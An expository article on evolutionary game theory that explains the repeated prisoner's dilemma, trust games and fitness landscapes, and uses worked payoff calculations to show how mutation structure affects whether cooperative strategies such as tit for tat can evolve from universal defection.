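# Fitness landscapes of repeated games and trust games, and how hard it is for evolution to find new strategies

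## Repeated games, trust games and fitness landscapes

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play games against one another, and in which those who do better leave more offspring or attract more imitators. It developed in the early 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to fights between animals. Economists and computer scientists later adopted it. Cooperation has long been one of its main subjects, because it is hard to see why helping others to one's own detriment should spread when those who accept help and give none do better.

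When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make their help depend on whether the other helped before, and cooperative strategies of this kind can persist once everybody uses them. But universal defection can persist too, and the first player to try cooperation among defectors has nobody to cooperate with. We therefore need to ask separately which strategies last once they are common and whether a population that starts with defection ever reaches the cooperative ones. The second question depends on which new strategies mutation produces and what happens to them while they are still rare.

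### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Repeated versions usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

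The donation game is a special case with only two parameters. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. All the sums below use b = 3 and c = 1, which give payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Defecting saves exactly c in the current round, whatever the other player does, which makes payoffs in the repeated game easy to calculate.

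After each round of the repeated game, another round follows with continuation probability δ. The expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The expected total payoff weights each round's payoff by the probability that the round takes place, which is 1 for the first round, δ for the second, δ² for the third, and so on.

The players don't know which round is the last. If they did, neither could punish a defection in that round, so selfish players would defect in it. Nothing they did in the second-to-last round could then change the last one, so they would defect in the second-to-last round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

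### Five strategies

A strategy for the repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history of play, and there are infinitely many histories. The five strategies below depend only on the outcome of the previous round, so each is fully described by a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, write such strategies as five probabilities of cooperating. For strategies that never randomise, each entry is C (cooperate) or D (defect).

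| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After own C, other's D | After own D, other's C | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD (always defect) | D | D | D | D | D |
| ALLC (always cooperate) | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT (tit for tat) | C | C | D | C | D |
| STFT (suspicious tit for tat) | D | C | D | C | D |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | C | C | D | D | C |

A TFT player opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. STFT follows the same rule but opens with defection. A WSLS player repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). TFT became famous when it won a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who asked game theorists for programs and ran them against each other in games of two hundred rounds. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued in 1993 that WSLS was the better strategy.

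The next table shows the first five rounds for the pairs that matter most, with each side's expected total in the donation game at δ = 0.9.

| Pair | First player's moves | Second player's moves | Expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT and TFT | C C C C C | C C C C C | 20 and 20 |
| TFT and ALLD | C D D D D | D D D D D | −1 and 3 |
| ALLC and ALLD | C C C C C | D D D D D | −10 and 30 |
| WSLS and ALLD | C D C D C | D D D D D | −5.3 and 15.8 |
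| STFT and ALLD | D D D D D | D D D D D | 0 and 0 |
| STFT and STFT | D D D D D | D D D D D | 0 and 0 |
| STFT and TFT | D C D C D | C D C D C | 11.1 and 8.9 |

TFT, ALLC and WSLS players all cooperate with one another in every round, so an observer could not tell which strategy a player was using unless someone defected. The strategies behave differently against a defector. A TFT player loses c once and then defects too, while a WSLS player loses c every second round, because it treats mutual defection as a bad payoff and responds by cooperating again.

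This readiness to try again helps when players make mistakes. Suppose one of two TFT players defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round while the first goes back to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting until another mistake happens or the game ends. Two WSLS players recover quickly. The one who defected by accident gets T and defects again, while the other gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P and switch back to cooperation.

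### The trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In a trust game, one player goes first and carries all the risk. An investor has $10 and can keep it or hand it to a trustee. If the investor hands it over, it triples to $30, and the trustee either returns half, leaving each player with $15, or keeps it all. Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle, in *Trust Among Strangers*, use these proportions and describe the game as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma played in alternating moves.

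If the game is played only once, a selfish trustee keeps all $30 rather than returning $15. An investor who foresees this keeps the $10. The investor ends with $10 and the trustee with nothing, although each could have had $15. The trustee's choice affects payoffs only if the investor hands over the money, so where no investor does, trustees who would have returned half earn exactly as much as trustees who would have kept everything.

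Real people do not behave like this. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran a version in which both players started with $10, the investor could send any part of it, and nobody could identify anyone else. According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 investors sent something. The average sent was $5.16 over all 32, and the average returned was $4.56, so investors lost a little money on average. Trustees varied a great deal. Of the 28 who were sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than the investor had sent. The selfish prediction clearly fails for the investors, but this does not help explain how trust evolved, because an explanation has to show where people like these come from and cannot assume them at the start.

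Repeating the game changes the trustee's incentives. Suppose the investor hands over the money every round until the trustee first keeps it all, and never again. An honest trustee then earns $15/(1−δ) in expectation, while one who cheats at once gets $30 and nothing more. Honesty therefore earns at least as much as cheating when δ ≥ 1/2, the bound Bicchieri and colleagues give.

### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and the folk theorem

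A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. A population in which everybody plays the same strategy is at a Nash equilibrium if no lone deviant could earn more than the rest.

In the donation game, TFT is a best reply to itself if the game is likely enough to continue. Cooperating with a TFT player costs c now and brings b in the next round, which takes place with probability δ. Cooperating in every round, as TFT does against itself, is therefore a best reply among all possible strategies exactly when δb ≥ c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, a player who always defects earns 3 against a TFT player, while two TFT players earn 20 each on average.

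ALLD is an equilibrium for every δ. An ALLD player never cooperates, whatever the other player does, so cooperating with one lowers a player's payoff by c and brings nothing in return. A single TFT player among defectors earns −1, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. Both strategies are therefore equilibria, but each player earns twenty points per game when everyone plays TFT and none when everyone plays ALLD.

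Maynard Smith and Price introduced a stricter test. Write E(A,B) for what a player of A earns against a player of B, and let a small share ε of a population of S players switch to a mutant strategy M. The S players now earn (1−ε)E(S,S) + εE(S,M), and the mutants earn (1−ε)E(M,S) + εE(M,M). When ε is tiny the first terms decide the comparison, unless they are equal, in which case the second terms do. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every possible M, either

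- E(S,S) > E(M,S), or
- E(S,S) = E(M,S) and E(S,M) > E(M,M).

Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, because P > S. In the repeated game, TFT meets neither condition against ALLC, because the two strategies tie on both comparisons. No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable.

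Nash equilibria pose the opposite problem, because there are far too many of them. García and van Veelen take a version of the folk theorem from Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's 1986 work. Under this theorem, any pair of payoffs that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome for large enough δ, provided both players get at least what they would from mutual defection. The players can sustain such a pair by following a fixed schedule of moves and both defecting from then on if either departs from it. Departing saves a player c in the current round but forfeits all future gains, so it is not worthwhile when δ is large enough.

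The schedule need not be fair or efficient. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other in two rounds out of three. The first averages 1 per round and the second 2⅓. Both do better than the 0 they would get from permanent defection, so the threat works on both, and the lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium, like full cooperation and full defection. The repeated trust game has many equilibria for the same reason, and Bicchieri and colleagues list as one drawback of the traditional theory that it offers "no way to predict which one will occur". The theorem establishes which outcomes can last, but it cannot show which one a population will reach, because it does not model a population, its starting point or how it changes.

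### Selection, drift and fixation

In an evolutionary model, each individual in a population of N has a strategy. The individuals play one another, and their payoffs determine their fitness, meaning their expected success in reproducing or being imitated. Selection is the tendency of fitter strategies to increase their share of the population. Mutation occasionally gives an individual a different strategy from its parent's. Drift is the change in shares due to chance alone, since in a finite population a fit individual may leave no offspring and a less fit one may leave several.

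Most simulations use one of two update rules. In the Moran process, one individual reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. In the Wright-Fisher process, N individuals drawn at random from a large pool of offspring replace the whole generation at once. Fitter parents contribute more offspring to the pool.

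Without further mutation, a new strategy in a finite population must end in one of two ways: it dies out, or it reaches fixation, which means that everybody has it. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cooperation in cancer, gives the probability that a single mutant reaches fixation. Let rⱼ be the chance that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1 in the next step, divided by the chance that it rises from j to j + 1. Then

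ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rₙ₋₁), with n = N.

If the mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, every ratio is 1, the sum in the denominator is N, and ρ = 1/N. This value is the benchmark for deciding whether selection favours a mutant. The first steps matter so much because r₁ is a factor in every term after the first, so poor odds while the mutant is alone lower ρ even if the mutant would do very well once common.

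*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with N = 100. One TFT player appears in a population of defectors, and payoffs are averaged over a long game, so TFT's loss in the first round does not count. The mutant reaches fixation with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Selection favours TFT here, but about 76 of every 77 such mutants still disappear. A strategy may have to arise many times before it spreads, so it matters how often mutation produces it.

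### Wright's fitness landscape

Biologists knew the problem of reaching a better state, rather than staying in one, long before game theory. The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the best-known picture of it in a 1932 paper for the International Congress of Genetics. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, describes the paper as a nontechnical account of a mathematical theory Wright had published the year before. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, says the congress's organiser, Wright's mentor E. M. East, feared biologists would miss the point without pictures.

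Wright began with what he called the field of possible gene combinations. Even with cautious assumptions about the number of genes, there were more combinations than particles in the universe, so a species could occupy only a minute part of the field. One of his diagrams showed 32 combinations, each one step away from five others and two steps from ten. He then gave each combination a height representing its adaptive value.

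A fitness landscape therefore consists of a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a fitness for each candidate. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) gives the same definition formally. For repeated games, the candidates are strategies, and two strategies are neighbours if one mutation turns one into the other. The first table above happens to match Wright's diagram. Its five entries, each C or D, give 2⁵ = 32 strategies, and if a mutation flips one entry, every strategy has five neighbours. Under that rule, TFT is one step from STFT and three steps from ALLD. Other rules make different strategies neighbours.

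A local peak is a strategy fitter than all its neighbours, even if a fitter one exists further away. A valley is a stretch of less fit strategies between peaks. A plateau is a connected set of neighbours with equal fitness, which *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) calls a neutral network. A landscape with many peaks is rugged, and one where fitness rises steadily towards a single peak is smooth.

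Two mutations are enough to produce a fitness valley. Suppose the starting type has fitness 2, either mutation alone lowers it to 1, and both together raise it to 3. The starting type is then a local peak, and reaching the higher peak takes two mutations, the first of which lowers fitness. In *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review for cancer researchers, Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that each mutation is harmful or helpful depending on whether the other is present. They note that a landscape of discrete types cannot have more than one peak without it.

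How much a valley matters depends on how the population moves. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, each mutant either takes over or vanishes before the next one appears, so the population moves like a single point from neighbour to neighbour. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* defines an accessible path, under these conditions, as one where fitness never falls. A population with no accessible path to a higher peak stays where it is unless it crosses the valley by chance. Wright saw this as the central problem of evolution. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond. He proposed that a species could reach them if it were split into small local groups. Drift would move some groups off their peak, a few would end up on the slope of a better one, and their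 migrants would spread the improvement. Biologists were still arguing about how often that happens more than seventy years later.

Pigliucci doubts that the problem is as serious as the picture suggests. Hills on a map have two horizontal dimensions, but Wright estimated that an accurate drawing of the gene field would need about 9,000. With so many directions, a population that seems stuck may have a way around the valley, and Sergey Gavrilets's later models of high-dimensional landscapes suggest that the difficulty of moving between peaks may disappear altogether. The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that any particular landscape has such routes. Each of the 32 strategies has only five neighbours, so one has to check strategy by strategy whether a route leads around a valley.

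In Wright's picture, each type also has one fixed height, but in a game its height depends on its opponents. At δ = 0.9, for example, TFT earns −1 per game against defectors and 20 against other TFT players.

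## How fitness changes when the opponents evolve too

In a game, a strategy's height on the fitness landscape is its average payoff against a random member of the current population, as in *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012). Every successful invasion changes the mix of opponents and therefore the heights. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution* (2013) describes this as a feedback loop in which selection changes the population, which in turn alters how selection acts.

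The calculations below use the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) instead of the donation game's. The continuation probability δ is still 0.9. The table gives the expected total payoff for the strategy on the left.

| Strategy | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| TFT | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| ALLC | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Each column shows the fitness landscape in a population where everyone plays the strategy at the top. Of the three strategies, ALLD does best among ALLD or ALLC players but worst among TFT players. Selection can also lower everyone's payoff. A single defector among ALLC players earns 50 while the others earn about 30, so defection spreads, and once everyone defects, each player earns 10. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a population under frequency-dependent selection generally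 does not evolve towards a fitness maximum.

### When tit for tat overtakes defection

Two defectors each earn 1 per round, or 10 in total on average. A TFT player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9. A lone TFT player among defectors therefore earns one point less than they do and is in a fitness valley, even though a population of TFT players would earn 30 each.

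Now let a share x of the population play TFT and the rest ALLD, with players meeting at random. The average payoffs are

- TFT: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- ALLD: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

TFT earns more when 17x > 1, so the threshold is x = 1/17, or about 6%. TFT spreads until everyone plays it if x starts above this threshold, and selection removes it if x starts below. Which strategy wins therefore depends only on how many players start with each, whereas on a fixed landscape the same strategy would always have higher fitness.

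The threshold falls as games get longer. Against a defector, TFT always loses the same single point, P − S, in the first round. Its advantage against another TFT player grows with the length of the game, because TFT earns 3/(1−δ) there and ALLD earns 5 + δ/(1−δ). The difference is (4δ−2)/(1−δ). TFT is ahead when x times this difference exceeds 1 − x, which gives

x > (1−δ)/(3δ−1), for δ > 1/2.

| δ | Expected rounds | Share TFT needs |
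|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

TFT never gets ahead when δ is 1/2 or less. As δ approaches 1, the share of TFT players needed for TFT to get ahead approaches zero but doesn't reach it, so the first TFT player always starts at a disadvantage.

In a small population the requirement is a little stricter, because players do not play against themselves. Among 100 players at δ = 0.9, seven TFT players still earn slightly less than the defectors, and eight earn more. The requirement is less strict if TFT players tend to meet one another. Even a tiny group can grow if each member plays more than one game in 21 within the group, since at exactly that rate a member averages 9 + 21/21 = 10, which is what defectors earn against each other.

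### Three things called a landscape

A landscape for games can show each strategy's payoff against a fixed set of opponents. Because the opponents never change, each strategy has one height, as in Wright's original picture. A computer search that trains strategies against a fixed panel climbs this kind of landscape. The heights show how well strategies do against the panel, but not what happens when other players copy them. For instance, against a panel of half ALLC and half ALLD, ALLD averages 30 and TFT only 19.5, but if a whole population switched to ALLD, each player would earn 10.

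A fitness landscape can also mean the payoff of a rare mutant against one resident strategy, as in each column of the first table. If the mutant earns more than the residents earn against one another, it can begin to spread. For strategies that use probabilities, the slope of this landscape at the resident's position is the selection gradient.

But a strategy that can invade does not always take over. An STFT player in a population of ALLC players defects once and then cooperates, earning 32 where the residents earn 30, so STFT can invade. A lone ALLC player among STFT players earns 27, while they earn only 10 from one another, so ALLC can invade as well. With only these two strategies present, the population settles where both earn the same, at an STFT share of 2/19, or about 11%. The rare-mutant landscape does not show this mixture. It also does not show when a strategy would succeed if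 it were more common. A lone TFT player in a population of defectors earns less than they do, but TFT would win once its share exceeded 1/17.

A third kind of landscape has whole populations as its points. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, built one for ALLD, TFT and ALLC. Each point consists of three shares that add up to one, so the points fill a triangle. Apart from random disturbances, the population moves through the triangle according to

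dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼqⱼᵢ − xᵢf̄.

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fⱼ is the average payoff of strategy j, and f̄ is the average payoff over the whole population. A child of a j player plays i with probability qⱼᵢ, which is 1 − 2μ for the parent's own strategy and μ for each of the other two. Xu and Wang added random disturbances, calculated the long-run probability P of finding the population in each state, and defined the state's potential as U = −ln P. The population spends much of its time in deep basins, so populations tend towards low ground on this landscape, rather than high ground as in Wright's picture.

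The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the games last forever, so TFT's loss in the first round no longer affects its average payoff. Instead, TFT players lose c from their average payoff per round for following a more complicated rule. This creates a similar valley. In a population of only TFT players and defectors, without mutation, TFT earns more than defection once its share exceeds c/2.

With a mutation rate of μ = 0.006 and c = 0.1, Xu and Wang found a single basin in which most players use TFT or ALLC. At c = 0.2 the population cycles instead. ALLC players become more common among the TFT players, defectors then exploit them, and TFT returns once there are few cooperators left to exploit. At c = 0.24 there is also a basin close to universal defection, and random disturbances can move the population between the cycle and this basin. At c = 0.35 only the defection basin remains. Raising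 the mutation rate had the opposite effect to raising c. At c = 0.22, defection was the only stable outcome at the lowest mutation rates, but at the highest rates a stable mixture replaced it, with more than a fifth of the players still defecting.

The potential cannot explain the loop by itself, because a population that only moved downhill would come to rest. Xu and Wang therefore divided the force on the population into a slope, which pulls it into the valley, and a flux, a steady circulation of probability that carries it around the loop. Together they show which outcomes are stable and how high the barriers between them are. They do little to explain how evolution discovers new strategies, because all three strategies are in the model from the beginning and each can mutate into either of the others with the same probability.

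Cycles like this don't require a repeated game. Heyde and Mahadevan (2026) found oscillations and chaos in a model where the fitness landscape depends on a regrowing resource that the population affects. Populations in the model could move in a definite direction even if the landscape started out flat.

### Richter's landscapes of moves on a network

The engineer Hendrik Richter's *Dynamic landscape models of coevolutionary games* (2018) instead keeps the heights fixed by making the opponents' moves part of the location. Each of N players in a network either cooperates or defects with the players they are linked to. A point on the landscape is a complete list of who cooperates, so there are 2ᴺ points, and two points are neighbours if they differ in one player's move. Because the list includes everybody's move, each player's payoff at a given point is fixed while the network stays the same.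 The landscape becomes dynamic when the links change.

At first this gives one landscape per player. With four players who all play one another, a player does best by defecting while the other three cooperate, for a payoff of 15, and worst by cooperating while they defect, for 0. The best point for one player is not the best for any other. Richter combined these landscapes by asking how likely each player is to pass on a move or lose it. Birth-death updating works like the Moran process. Under death-birth updating, less fit players are more likely to die, and a randomly chosen player fills the gap. The height of a point is

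2 / (1 + exp(αs/N)), with α = 5,

where s adds up each player's birth probability times their death probability.

Under this formula, s depends only on the players' total payoff if any player can replace any other with equal probability. Points on the landscape with a high total payoff are high under death-birth updating and low under birth-death updating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a linked pair earns 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so every switch to cooperation raises the total. The landscape must therefore have a single peak, and Richter found exactly one in every case he tested without restrictions on replacement. The peak is universal cooperation under death-birth updating and universal defection under birth-death updating.

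Richter compared this with the snowdrift game, in which T > R > S > P, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Its landscapes had many local maxima, and the number grew with N. His payoffs partly explain why there were so many. With T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a pair earns 6 whether one or both cooperate, which puts many neighbouring points at the same height. Richter counted a point as a local maximum if no neighbour was higher, so points on a plateau could count too. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing coevolutionary games with dynamic fitness landscapes* (Richter, 2018), he also tried T = 7 and found slightly more maxima. In the prisoner's dilemma, that value breaks the usual condition 2R > T + S, since a cooperator and a defector then earn 7 between them and two cooperators earn 6.

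Counting maxima requires checking every point, which was feasible for up to 20 players, or about a million points. To measure ruggedness, Richter took random walks of 10,000 steps and calculated the correlation r between the heights of successive points. The correlation length is −1/ln|r|, so r = 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps and r = 0.5 gives about 1.4. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape. By this measure, the two games looked about equally rugged, and their landscapes became smoother as the number of players grew.

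Ruggedness and the number of maxima were poor predictors of whether cooperation or defection would reach fixation. Information content was a better one. It classifies each step of the walk as up, down or level, and measures how varied the changes between these directions are. Higher information content went with lower fixation probabilities and longer fixation times. This may be partly because the analysis pooled populations of different sizes, and fixation is less likely and slower in larger populations. However, Richter reports that information content remained the clearer predictor when he treated each size separately.

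The players in this model choose moves on a network, and none of them uses TFT or any other strategy that responds to earlier rounds. The single peak in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not show that the landscape of repeated-game strategies is smooth. Richter's construction could in principle cover the 32 strategies introduced earlier, but 20 players would then have 32²⁰ possible configurations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

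### The NK model and very long climbs

The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, is a standard way for biologists to model landscapes that are more or less rugged. It has N genes, each with two possible states. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes, and total fitness is the sum of these contributions. With K = 0, each gene has one best state regardless of the others, so the landscape is smooth and a climb to the peak takes at most N steps.

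With K = N − 1, changing any gene changes every contribution. If the contributions are random, a combination has probability 1/(N+1) of being fitter than all N of its neighbours, which makes it a peak. For N = 5 there are 32 combinations, so there are 32/6, or about five, peaks on average. The parts of a repeated-game strategy also interact, because a response matters only if play reaches the outcome that triggers it. Against ALLD, for example, a strategy's response to mutual cooperation makes no difference.

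Wright worried about how a population gets from one peak to a higher one. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that even the nearest peak can be impossible to reach in practice when K is 2 or more.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, Weighted 2SAT, into an NK landscape. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of weighted conditions, each involving two variables. The aim is to find an assignment where no single change can increase the total weight of the conditions that hold. Kaznatcheev gave each condition its own gene, linked to the genes for its two variables. This gene contributes the condition's weight if the condition holds, plus one point if the gene is on, so all the condition genes are on at any peak. Once they are on, changing a variable's gene increases fitness exactly when changing that variable increases the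 puzzle's total weight.

Computer scientists already knew that some versions of this puzzle are extremely slow to solve by successive improvements. This means that some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2ᶜᴺ steps, for some constant c > 0. The puzzle is also among the hardest in a class of problems called PLS, where the task is to find a solution that no small change improves. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that some problems in this class have no fast solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2, even with sexual reproduction, drift or several mutations at once.

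Even a landscape with only one peak can take a long time to climb. Kaznatcheev adapted a result about the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, to landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. From every point on these landscapes, an uphill route of at most N steps leads to the peak. Yet on some of them, a population that takes a random beneficial mutation at each step will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows exponentially with N^(1/3). In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev calls a landscape hard if finding a local peak takes an infeasible amount of time, and easy if it takes a moderate number of steps.

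*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a landscape of 41 two-state variables in which one uphill path takes 10,231 steps to reach a point that differs from the start in a single variable. A population could avoid this path by changing that variable directly. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed landscapes where every uphill path from a particular starting point is exponentially long, even though the interactions between variables are sparse. When the interactions form a tree, by contrast, no uphill path takes more than N(N+1)/2 steps.

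### How much carries over to games

A footnote in Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper limits the model to frequency-independent selection, so the theorems do not apply directly to a population of players who face each other. They can apply to payoffs against a fixed set of opponents, but they are worst-case results, which prove that hard landscapes exist without showing that the repeated prisoner's dilemma produces any. With 32 strategies, an uphill path on a fixed landscape can have at most 31 steps. A strategy that responds to the last two rounds needs 16 responses, which gives 65,536 combinations, not counting the opening moves, so extremely long climbs are conceivable for strategies with longer memories.

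When the opponents evolve, the reasoning behind the theorems no longer holds. On a fixed landscape with finitely many points, a population that only moves uphill can never return to an earlier point, so it must eventually stop. In a game, it can cycle. Xu and Wang's loop needs only three strategies, so a population may never settle even when there is no exponentially long path. Changes in fitness can also let a population leave a local peak, as they do for TFT once it has passed its threshold.

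*Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) left "game landscapes", with frequency-dependent fitness, to future work. Kaznatcheev's thesis, *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (2020), treats fitness as a single number in its first part and as a function of the population in its second. The second part also measures the games that lung cancer cells play. *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) combines the two ideas and proves that frequency dependence can speed up evolution.

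That proof builds on Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning, in which an environment is a set of challenges and the best response to each. In the Parity environment, the best response depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even. In Valiant's model, evolution with fixed fitness cannot adapt to this environment. Kaznatcheev let the resident and the mutant play a game whose payoffs depend on their shares of the population, and showed that evolution then reaches the best response in polynomial time.

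Single mutations first take the population to one of exponentially many local peaks. It then moves from peak to peak, each time by a double mutation followed by a single one, until it reaches the highest. Short bursts of frequency dependence are enough to make this possible. The proof covers one specially structured environment, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma may not have similar shortcuts. Each move between peaks also requires two changes at once, so even with frequency dependence, the route depends on which new types mutation can produce in a single step.

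## Which strategies are one mutation apart

Many models of evolving strategies use uniform mutation, under which a mutant is equally likely to have any of the other strategies. Every strategy is then one mutation from every other, so a population of defectors can produce a TFT player in a single step. If a mutation changes only part of a strategy, some changes can no longer happen in a single step. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) compares the two rules using the same game, payoffs and strategies.

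### Eight strategies on a cube

García and Traulsen used the eight pure strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Three digits give each strategy's first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. A 0 means cooperate and a 1 means defect. Under their alternative to uniform mutation, each mutation flips one digit, so the strategies form the corners of a cube and each has three neighbours.

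The last column of the table gives the expected total payoff for a single player of each strategy among defectors, in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Code | Strategy | Neighbours | Total among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ALLC | TFT, reverse TFT, SALLC | −10 |
| 001 | TFT | ALLC, NALLD, STFT | −1 |
| 010 | Reverse TFT (cooperate, then do the opposite of the other's last move) | ALLC, NALLD, reverse STFT | −10 |
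| 011 | NALLD (cooperate once, then always defect) | TFT, reverse TFT, ALLD | −1 |
| 100 | SALLC (defect once, then always cooperate) | ALLC, STFT, reverse STFT | −9 |
| 101 | STFT | TFT, SALLC, ALLD | 0 |
| 110 | Reverse STFT (defect, then do the opposite of the other's last move) | reverse TFT, SALLC, ALLD | −9 |
| 111 | ALLD | NALLD, STFT, reverse STFT | 0 |

ALLD and TFT differ in two digits, so a population of defectors can reach TFT only through STFT or NALLD. In a population of NALLD and ALLD players, NALLD earns one point less than ALLD, however common it is. STFT earns the same as ALLD, so it can become common only by chance.

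García and Traulsen placed these strategies in a Moran process with a fixed population size. A player's fitness was exp(βπ), where π is the average payoff and β is the intensity of selection. They assumed that mutations are rare enough for everyone in the population to play the same strategy nearly all the time, which let them calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. They checked these calculations against averages over 500 simulation runs.

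Without selection, the population would spend an eighth of its time with each strategy, and so a quarter in total with ALLC and TFT, the two that fully cooperate with themselves. Earlier work had often used only ALLC, TFT and ALLD. García and Traulsen objected that this choice favours cooperation, because the population would then spend two thirds of its time cooperating even without selection.

Under uniform mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When mutations flipped one digit, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower intensity, and the population spent substantially less time in full cooperation. The mutation rule also affected the results in simulations with a higher mutation rate.

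### Why the missing jump matters

For example, in a population of 100 with the donation-game payoffs averaged per round and β = 1, a single TFT player among defectors reaches fixation with probability 4.7%, despite its initial disadvantage, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. Under uniform mutation, one mutant in seven plays TFT, so each mutation in a population of defectors has a 0.67% chance of leading directly to a population of TFT players.

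With one-digit mutation, that chance is zero. The best remaining route starts with STFT. One mutant in three plays STFT, and an STFT mutant has a 1% chance of reaching fixation, so each mutation has a 0.33% chance of completing this first step. The population must then get from STFT to TFT.

The one-digit rule also makes TFT easier to lose. ALLC ties with TFT and can replace it by chance, and it now accounts for one mutant in three instead of one in seven. The rule prevents a direct jump from ALLC to ALLD, but three single changes lead there, and selection favours each one because the mutant earns more than the residents. A reverse TFT player among ALLC players earns 29 while the residents earn 20. An NALLD player among reverse TFT players earns 26.3 while they earn 10.5, and an ALLD player among NALLD players earns 3 while they earn 2.

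Stronger selection makes TFT's initial disadvantage more important. At β = 10, a TFT player among defectors reaches fixation with probability only 0.5%, half that of a neutral mutant. A direct mutation from ALLD to TFT then helps cooperation much less, which fits García and Traulsen's finding that ALLD wins under very strong selection even when mutation is uniform.

### When mutation outweighs payoffs

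Mutation can also favour one strategy by producing it more often. García and Traulsen showed this for two strategies, A and B. A earns a against A and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against B. An A player's offspring plays B with probability μ(A→B), and a B player's offspring plays A with probability μ(B→A).

The population switches from A to B when a B mutant appears and reaches fixation. The rate of this switch is proportional to μ(A→B) times B's fixation probability. The rate of the opposite switch is proportional to μ(B→A) times A's fixation probability. In a large population of N players, A's fixation probability divided by B's is about exp[βN(a + b − c − d)/2]. A is therefore more common in the long run when

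a + b − c − d > (2/βN) ln[μ(A→B)/μ(B→A)].

When the two mutation rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and A wins if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two strategies. If the rates differ enough, either strategy can win.

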